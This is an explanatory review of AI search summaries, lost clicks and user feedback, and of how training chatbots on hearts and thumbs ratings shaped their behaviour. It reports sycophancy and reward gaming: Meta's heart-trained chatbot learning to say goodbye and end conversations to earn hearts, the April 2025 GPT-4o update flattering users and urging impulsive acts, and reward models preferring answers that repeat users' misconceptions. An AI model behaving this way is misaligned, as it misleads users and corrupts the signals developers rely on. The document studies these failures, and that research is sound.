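In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

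These figures don't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, but only 8% of searches of one or two words did. Someone who types "facebook" wants a link, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not. Suppose people click a result in 6% of question searches and 17% of other searches, whether or not a summary appears. If questions make up 80% of searches with a summary and 20% of those without, the click rates will be about 8% and 15%, which match Pew's figures even though the summaries in this example have no effect. Pew also reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some pages may have looked different in March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which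 reports the same click rates, therefore makes no causal claims.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the US installed a Chrome extension and agreed to keep it for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It changed nothing for another 396. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

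| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary, unpaid results by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without such a click. A June 2026 revision of the paper puts these figures at 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that didn't trigger an overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The overviews had no measurable effect on how often people searched or clicked on adverts.

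The experiment also makes Pew's results more convincing. Among people who saw Google as usual, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an overview than on those without one, which is the comparison Pew made. The randomised comparison found almost the same drop, 38%, so differences between kinds of search probably explain little of the gap Pew found.

The remaining 295 participants got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which is much more like an assistant. They clicked on 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.52 among people who saw the usual Google, although Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Many people in this group dropped out or installed other software to get around AI Mode, so those who stayed may not be typical.

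In a survey at the end, people with and without overviews were equally satisfied with Google, at about 4 out of 5. A company that relied on such surveys would have missed that people were using the two versions of the page quite differently.

### What Google loses with the clicks

Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so clicks across all searches fell by less, about a fifth, from 0.64 per search to 0.52. On searches with Overviews, losing 38% of clicks would raise the standard error of an estimate by about 27%, which Google could offset by collecting data for 60% longer. The loss matters mainly for rare searches, which may get only a few clicks a year.

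Some of the lost clicks were also more informative than others. When the overview was at the top of the page, clicks per 100 searches fell from 23 to 12 on the first result, from 9 to 4 on the second and from 5 to 2 on the third. Joachims's rule counts a click only as a preference over skipped results above it, so only clicks below the first result can show a preference. Clicks on the second and third results fell by at least as large a proportion as clicks on the first.

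The clicks lost to AI overviews were probably about as useful as the ones that remained. The revised paper found no measurable difference in how quickly people left the sites they opened, how long they stayed or how often they returned to search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. This counts against Google's explanation for websites' lost traffic, which is roughly that overviews mainly remove careless clicks.

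An AI overview changes which users click, and collecting data for longer won't fix that. Suppose the overview's advice is to blot a wine stain with cold water, which works on fresh stains. People with fresh stains read it and leave, while people with week-old stains click through to a page. The search engine may then treat clicks on pages about old stains as the preference of everyone who asks about wine stains.

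Some searches have moved to chatbots altogether. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people who started using a chatbot kept searching as before for about five months, and then their use of traditional search engines fell by 21.7%. But Google told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that its US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews. Both can be true because many Google users haven't taken up chatbots.

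### Telling satisfaction from giving up

When overviews make people leave without clicking, a search engine needs to know whether they got what they wanted. This problem is older than AI answers. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) noted that engineers generally treated such abandonment as a bad sign, although Google's results pages already gave weather reports, share prices and phone numbers. They defined a good abandonment as one in which the results page met the user's need, so there was no reason to click or search again.

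Li and colleagues sampled Google searches from 2008 that had no click or further search within 24 hours. They judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the US, the answer was yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% on PCs. In Japan, the figures were 32.3% and 19.0%. These are upper limits, because they couldn't tell what users wanted or whether they got it. When they checked Google's real results for the searches rated yes or maybe, the page clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of cases on phones and 56% on PCs. It didn't in the rest, such as a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport.

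They ruled out the query "how to ace an amazon phone interview" because a results page couldn't reasonably hold enough detail to answer it. An AI Overview can now give several paragraphs of advice. As written answers cover more questions, more abandonments could be good, but more users could also leave with a plausible but wrong answer.

*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the way people moved around the page could distinguish good abandonment from bad. The researchers gave 60 people short tasks on a phone, such as finding a celebrity's hair colour, and asked how satisfied they were. Total time on the page did not indicate whether people were satisfied. Dissatisfied people swiped slightly more and spent slightly less time on the answer box relative to its size.

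A model that combined these signs with the history of the search session classified 75% of abandoned searches correctly. Without the swipes and reading times, the figure was 73%. Calling every abandonment bad was right 68% of the time, and assuming success whenever the user didn't rephrase was right 61% of the time. Rephrasing was the strongest sign of failure, but partly because of how the data was labelled. If someone searched three times and ended up satisfied, Williams and colleagues counted the first two searches as failures.

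They also deliberately left out which kinds of answer box were on the page, although this information raised the accuracy to 78%. They did so because if a search engine learned that weather boxes went with satisfied users, it could raise its score by showing more weather boxes, which would be reward hacking.

Ten years later, the problem is still hard. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's latest attempt. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned searches had succeeded and that 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click had not. The sample deliberately included a larger share of difficult sessions than usual, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches.

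Microsoft then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from users' behaviour alone. It classifies an abandoned search as a success if the user spent time on the results page without scanning far down it or struggling to rephrase the query. On abandoned searches, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for Microsoft's previous rule.

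That is good enough for comparing two versions of a search engine but poor for judging one answer. Suppose the model correctly labels 68% of satisfied users and 68% of dissatisfied users, and half of the people who leave are satisfied. About a third of the people it labels satisfied will be dissatisfied. If a better version raises the share of satisfied users from 50% to 55%, the model's estimate will rise only from 50% to 51.8%. To detect that improvement, Microsoft would need nearly eight times as many searches as it would with perfect labels, but a large search engine has plenty of searches.

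The model has already changed how Microsoft interprets its experiments. One new ranking increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment, and another did the reverse. Based on clicks alone, the first looked worth releasing and the second worth rejecting, but Microsoft investigated both further. However, the judges inferred success from watching people search, without asking them whether they were satisfied.

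### Which stage went wrong

A thumbs-down can show that an AI answer failed without showing which step went wrong. In *NExT-Search*, Dai and colleagues give the example of a request to plan a trip to the SIGIR 2025 conference. The system might split the request into searches for flights, dates, hotels and sightseeing, but leave out the registration fee. It might retrieve a page about the 2023 conference. Or it might find the right page and still write the wrong dates.

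Suppose each of the three stages works 90% of the time, independently, and any failure spoils the answer. About 27% of answers will then be bad, and retrieval will have failed in only 37% of those. A developer who adjusted retrieval after every thumbs-down would be adjusting a stage that had worked in the other 63%.

One of the two remedies Dai and colleagues propose is User Debug Mode, which lets the user see and correct each stage. For the conference trip, the user might delete the search for sightseeing, add one for registration, move the official website above a news article and correct the dates. The system reruns the later stages after each change. It also saves the original and the correction as a pair from a known stage, with the correction as the preferred version. This gives the developer back something like the pairwise comparisons that a single answer doesn't provide.

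The other remedy, Shadow User Mode, is for people who don't want to do all this. An AI agent learns a user's preferences from past behaviour and suggests the corrections the user would probably make, so the user only has to confirm them. As the agent improves, it could take over more of the work. Dai and colleagues also suggest a marketplace where people could sell their corrected searches to others with similar problems.

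Dai and colleagues present all this as a vision for future research and report no experiment. Few people who won't press a thumbs button seem likely to edit a list of search queries, even for money. Simulated users would supply far more feedback, but they acknowledge that it could be noisy. A less ambitious solution is for the developer to record the queries and pages behind every answer, so that an annotator or an AI judge could work out what went wrong in the bad ones. The developer would still need to know which answers were bad.

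### The signals that remain

A search engine that shows a written answer still gets some implicit feedback, but most of it has more than one plausible meaning.

| What the user does | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a cited source | Wants to read more | Doubts the claim |
| Clicks an ordinary result | Has become curious about a related topic | Still needs the information |
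| Searches again | Has moved on to the next question | Is trying to get a better answer |
| Spends a long time on the answer | Is reading it | Is struggling to understand it |
| Leaves | Has what they came for | Has given up |

Clicks on cited sources would help with the attribution problem because each one points to a particular page, but by Pew's figures a search engine gets only about ten such clicks per thousand summaries. Google's Gemini app once had a similar feature, a button that led to related Google searches, which the company built to help users catch the model's mistakes. A Google witness, Hsiao, told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that people very rarely clicked it. Hsiao also considered it a product failure if someone had to search after using Gemini. Aliannejadi and colleagues mention changes of topic and follow-up questions as other signals that developers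 could learn to interpret.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the meaning of a click changes under an AI overview. In ordinary search, engineers usually take a page visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign of success. Under an overview, the same visit may mean that the page supplied something the overview had left out. Engineers need to know what the overview and the page contained to tell the difference.

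The researchers, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, therefore gave a language model the query, the overview, the text of the pages the user saw or opened, and the user's next query. The model interpreted each piece of behaviour separately, then predicted the user's satisfaction with the overview on a scale of one to five. It did better than the existing methods they tested.

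To train and test the model, they used a pop-up questionnaire to collect satisfaction ratings for 6,589 searches. This complicates the claim that single answers make developers depend on explicit ratings. A developer may not need a rating for every answer, but it does seem to need some to work out what users' behaviour means when they don't leave one. Any bias in who fills in the questionnaire would also carry over to the model.

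### Did Google's clicks make its AI better?

Evidence from the antitrust case against Google suggests that clicks aren't essential for training AI models, because Google's clicks don't seem to have given it a large advantage over its rivals. Google left its click data out of Gemini's initial training. According to testimony cited in the September 2025 opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't use such data in the initial training of their models either. Although OpenAI had far less click data than Google, ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%, by OpenAI's estimate.

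This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers usually teach a model what users prefer after its initial training. At that stage, Google used what the court's opinion calls "Search data" to train the model that writes AI Overviews. The Justice Department and the states never explained what this data was, how much Google used or how much difference it made. Their expert witness, Durrett, thought that better search results should logically lead to better answers, but gave no opinion on whether Google's AI products were better than its rivals'. The court refused to make Google share the data because nobody had shown that it gave Google an advantage, though the court did not rule one out.

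Clicks also affect the answers indirectly. Before Gemini answers a question, it can look up web pages with a Google system called FastSearch, which ranks them using signals from RankEmbed, a model that learned partly from clicks. FastSearch retrieves fewer pages than an ordinary Google search and returns results faster, but they are not as good. If it picks a bad page about wine stains, Gemini may repeat the bad advice. Google also has to keep retraining RankEmbed on recent data, so its AI answers depend partly on the kind of clicks they discourage.

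RankEmbed needs only a small fraction of Google's data, so Google can probably lose a fifth of its clicks without much harm. Companies that began with an assistant are in a different position. OpenAI, for example, decided to build its own search index after having problems with the quality of outside search providers. If ChatGPT's users click on sources as rarely as Google's users click on the links in AI summaries, OpenAI will have few clicks to help it learn how to rank results.

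## Training Meta AI on heart reactions

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, shows one answer at a time, but users can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Eric Han and colleagues at Meta describe what happened when they trained the chatbot to earn more hearts.

### What a heart means

Users add a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Han and colleagues call this signal implicit, although feedback that people give on purpose is normally called explicit. Their choice makes more sense under the narrower definition in Microsoft's design guide *Use existing public rating or interaction data as feedback for the system*, which defines explicit feedback as information that a user intentionally provides "for system improvement". The guide cautions that a "like" on social media doesn't always mean that the person wants more posts of the same kind. Similarly,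 someone who adds a heart to "Sleep well!" may just be saying goodnight back rather than rating the answer.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. They looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that answers that get hearts bring people back, since someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both add hearts and return.

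### Counting silence as a no

Han and colleagues trained the reward model for hearts on one million messages, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. Meta AI has to send about 100 million messages to collect that many. In principle, raising the share doesn't affect how the model ranks messages, because it multiplies every message's odds of a heart by the same number, about 111.

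The zeros are harder to justify because they include messages that people liked without adding a heart, as well as messages they disliked. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had crowdworkers judge messages from BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot that the public could try in 2022. The crowdworkers judged 82.5% of unrated messages to be good, compared with 89.7% of those with a thumbs-up and 38.4% of those that users had marked as off topic. A missing rating was therefore almost as good a sign as a thumbs-up. Complaints, which the heart labels don't include, were much more informative about quality than praise was.

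The labels accurately record who adds hearts to which messages. But the score is a poor measure of quality, because kinds of messages that rarely get hearts will score low however good they are. A correct conversion of ounces to grams might satisfy everyone and get no hearts. A score based on copying would favour factual answers instead. In their simulations of copying, Wang and colleagues got the best estimates by correcting both for satisfied users who leave no signal and for differences in how likely people are to leave one. Correcting only for the first gave worse results on most measures.

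The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score the answers that ten earlier versions of the chatbot gave to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in A/B tests in how often users reacted with hearts. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. However, Meta hadn't directly trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so training hadn't pushed them to exploit the reward model's flaws.

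### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. All three also used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the best score.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
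|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model was trained on annotators' comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the differences between scores matter. If the model's scores are on that formula's scale, annotators would prefer the original version to the weight-0.1 version about 52% of the time, and to the weight-0.3 version about 56%.

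The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about the same length. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A pleasant conversation that is ending anyway produces both a farewell and a heart, but the reward model gave farewells high scores. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". The weight-0.3 version sometimes responded to gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

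Showing users two answers to the same greeting would probably have prevented this, because someone who has just said hello would be unlikely to choose a farewell over an offer of help. When hearts come from separate conversations, it is hard to tell whether people liked the answer or were just about to leave.

In a small test of learning from separate conversations, Han and colleagues took a public set of pairwise comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But each label still came from someone comparing two answers, and every answer had a label, so the test didn't include the users who leave no reaction or the habit of adding hearts to farewells.

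The increase in goodbyes directly explains little of the rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" get twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. Ending conversations early could have had a larger effect, because Meta measured hearts per prompt. If a user adds one heart per conversation, shortening the conversation from five prompts to four raises the heart rate by 25%, even though the user is no happier.

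The heart model also penalised some proper refusals, since people rarely add a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate, and safety violations still rose slightly. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. Users add hearts to answers they believe are correct, but someone who gets friendly, confident advice to use bleach on a wool rug may add the heart before trying it.

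Han and colleagues thought the smaller weight struck a good balance. For future versions, they suggested using the heart reward only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that the chatbot could still say goodbye when the user was leaving.

### What a million prompts can show

In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts give the original version about 1,000 hearts and the weight-0.1 version about 1,097. The standard error of the difference is about 46 hearts, so the gain of 97 hearts is only 2.1 standard errors. The p-value is 0.034, so two equally popular versions would differ by at least this much in 3.4% of such tests. The true gain could plausibly be from 0.7% to 19%.

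Even this probably overstates the precision, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned versions to users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. If this doubled the variance, the p-value would rise to about 0.13 and the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant, though the 28% gain would still be clear.

A developer needs about 1.6 million prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in hearts, assuming independence. Detecting a 1% rise with the same probability takes nearly 160 million. If users marked 10% of messages instead of 0.1%, about 15,000 prompts would be enough to detect the 10% rise.

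### How many people leave ratings

Researchers often write that 1–3% of users leave thumbs ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* takes this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users. The source for *DRIFT* appears to be a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a software vendor. Neither paper measured the rate.

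Measured rates of user feedback vary widely. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google software developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The table compares their thumbs ratings with those for BlenderBot 3 and with heart reactions to Meta AI.

| | Share of the chatbot's messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
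| Hearts on Meta AI | 0.1% | – | – |
| Thumbs on Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | 2% | – |
| Thumbs on BlenderBot 3 | about 4.5% | 19% | 31% |

Much of the variation comes from whether feedback is counted per message, per conversation or per user. Google's 372 developers rated about 120 conversations, so up to a third of them could have left at least one rating. "1–3% of users" may therefore be about right as a share of conversations but far too low as a share of users. BlenderBot's visitors were also trying out a research demo, and may have been more willing to help than people with work to do.

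Ratings cluster within conversations. BlenderBot conversations with at least one rating had two or three on average, which is another reason to doubt that Meta's heart reactions were independent of each other.

People report rating far more often than these logs suggest. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons. Of those, 53% said they did so about half or more of the times they used ChatGPT. The survey may have attracted unusually keen users, or people may remember rating more often than they did.

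### Who rates and why most people don't

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, includes a sample of 42,857 thumbs ratings from October 2024, of which 75.7% were positive, and a sample of the same size from November, of which 73.4% were. According to the study, raters are self-selected, and the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. BlenderBot's ratings, by contrast, were split about evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

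Raters also report some kinds of problem more than others. Respondents to the *Constraining Participation* survey mostly gave feedback on how well ChatGPT had performed and were less likely to raise social or ethical concerns, such as biased or harmful answers. Only 29% had ever written comments, from which the developer could learn the reason for a rating.

Nam and colleagues think the response rate is low mainly because people have little motivation to interrupt their work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (*Feedback by Design*, 2026) draw on a similar idea from psychology, that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort and social downsides. They interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. For example, someone who can't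 check an answer has little basis for rating it.

A better interface can lower these barriers. Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot called FeedbackGPT with six features to help users give feedback. In a test with 20 people, it drew more frequent and better feedback than ChatGPT's ordinary interface. Sharma and colleagues count corrections typed during a conversation as feedback, so the test doesn't show that people would press thumbs buttons more often. Frequent requests for ratings can also make users less satisfied, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*.

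### How much developers need the ratings

Meta trained a working assistant without hearts, using helpfulness and safety rewards that both came from annotators' pairwise comparisons. Adding a heart reward mainly changed the assistant's tone. OpenAI likewise added thumbs ratings to a system that already had other rewards. A developer that shows one answer therefore doesn't have to train on users' ratings, but Meta still depended on explicit feedback from annotators.

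Ratings are harder to replace as a check on other signals. Nam and colleagues had an AI model judge whether developers' next messages sounded pleased or annoyed, which gave a signal on about 8% of turns. They compared these judgments with thumbs ratings and found a significant association, though only 32 turns had both a rating and a message that wasn't neutral. The AI model also agreed with the researchers' own labels on 75% of a sample of messages, so an assistant's developer could still do some checking without ratings.

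The dataset behind *DRIFT* also relies on ratings. It contains 10,632 conversations in which users seemed dissatisfied and 4,478 in which they seemed satisfied. GPT-4 judged this from what users typed, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings.

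## The GPT-4o update and whether single answers favour sycophancy

Meta tested its chatbots trained on heart reactions on only some of its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on thumbs ratings to all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week. It withdrew the model within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show on its own that judging one answer at a time rewards flattery.

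### The April 2025 update

The model was a new version of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had used since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them into one model. This time the changes included new ways of using feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

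OpenAI used the thumbs ratings as an additional reward, alongside rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

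An example with invented figures shows how changes that pass their tests individually can fail in combination. Suppose a user plans to bleach a wool rug. The primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward does the reverse. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.6, the frank answer still leads by 0.4. If other changes instead halve the weight of the primary reward, the frank answer leads by 0.5. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

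OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

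### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in its tone and style. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

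OpenAI's A/B tests include side-by-side comparisons as well as ratings. If seeing a second answer protected people from flattery, the side-by-side results might have revealed the problem, but they didn't prevent the release. OpenAI's account doesn't give the result for each measure, so users may have rated the update highly but shown little preference for it in the comparisons.

An overall win rate can also hide a warning about flattery. Suppose flattery matters in a tenth of the comparisons, and the new version wins 40% of those and 53% of the rest. It then wins 51.7% overall and looks like an improvement.

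In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer follow-up, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and sometimes to try models on volunteers first. It still called user feedback critical to its decisions.

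These remedies change when people judge the model and who can overrule them, but not how many answers they see. If the problem was short-term feedback, a second answer might not have helped much, because someone choosing between two answers about the rug hasn't tried the bleach yet, and neither has someone who presses thumbs-up.

### Flattery with and without an alternative

Single answers may favour sycophancy because a user who is told that bleaching the rug is a sensible plan, and sees no franker answer, has little reason to doubt it. A thumbs-up then mostly records whether the user liked the answer. Hsee's experiment with the music dictionaries somewhat supports this, since people who saw only one dictionary gave little weight to what it lacked.

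The reply is that people may choose the flattering answer even when they see both. Suppose that flattery adds f to the score a user would otherwise give an answer. The chance of a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is then

σ(s + f − c_u)

If the user compares it with an equally good answer that doesn't flatter, the threshold c_u cancels, and the chance of choosing the flattering answer is

σ((s + f) − s) = σ(f)

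The effect of flattery, f, doesn't cancel out. Single answers favour sycophancy only if f is larger when people see one answer than when they see two.

That probably depends on the question. The frank answer about bleach contains a fact that should change the reader's mind. But if someone asks whether it was fair to leave their sister out of a party, a frank answer may offer little except disapproval, and reading it could make the flattering answer more attractive by contrast.

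### What people choose when they see two answers

The early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

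Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave crowdworkers two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions. One agreed with the misconception as persuasively as possible, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the misconceptions and weren't allowed to look anything up. A second answer therefore helps readers only as far as they can tell which one is right.

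The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the flattering response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the flattering response, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering response still scored higher 45% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked again at the Anthropic comparisons, along with Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

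| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. But much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims, which isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. They also cite a study of four datasets in which preferred answers were sycophantic only slightly more often than rejected ones.

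However, when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, compared with a 3.4-point advantage among Anthropic's crowdworkers and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Arena voters also favoured agreement more strongly when the stakes were high than when they were low. These voters were comparing two answers, so seeing an alternative doesn't prevent people from rewarding flattery.

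The difference may arise because Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this produces more sycophantic assistants, because a person who shares the misconception in a question will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. The three datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models, so comparing them can't confirm the conjecture. If the conjecture is correct, moving from annotators' comparisons to users' ratings would increase sycophancy even if everyone saw the same number of answers.

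### How training enlarges a small preference

A preference of 55% to 45% sounds too weak to cause much trouble. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why it can. RLHF makes each answer more probable by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. In a simple case, all answers that agree with a user's false belief have one score and all those that correct it have another. Let d be the amount by which the agreeing answers score higher, and let k be the strength of the training, which is 1 divided by the β that limits how far the assistant can move from its starting point. Then

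new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(k × d)

If people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a d of about 0.2. Suppose the assistant agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training raises that rate to 23% with a k of 1, and to 65% with a k of 10. If people instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same strong training would cut the rate to about 3%. So the direction of people's preference can matter more than its size. If the rate is zero before training, it stays at zero.

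A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences, because the reward model averages log-odds rather than wins. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it recommends something so dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and training makes agreement less common. This is an advantage of comparisons if readers recognise the danger.

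Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per question, the share of kept answers that agreed with the user rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest.

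They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This would work with scores learned from either thumbs ratings or comparisons, but the developer needs a reliable way to detect such answers.

Sycophancy doesn't come only from preferences in the feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. In a separate test, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

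### How people rate a single flattering answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Nobody saw both versions, so each participant rated one without comparing it with the other.

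People rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality (about 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the AI more. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give the percentage, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

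Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to an earlier version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), they used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering AI as for the critical one. This fits the argument that people need to see an alternative answer to recognise flattery, but it doesn't show that seeing one would have changed their ratings.

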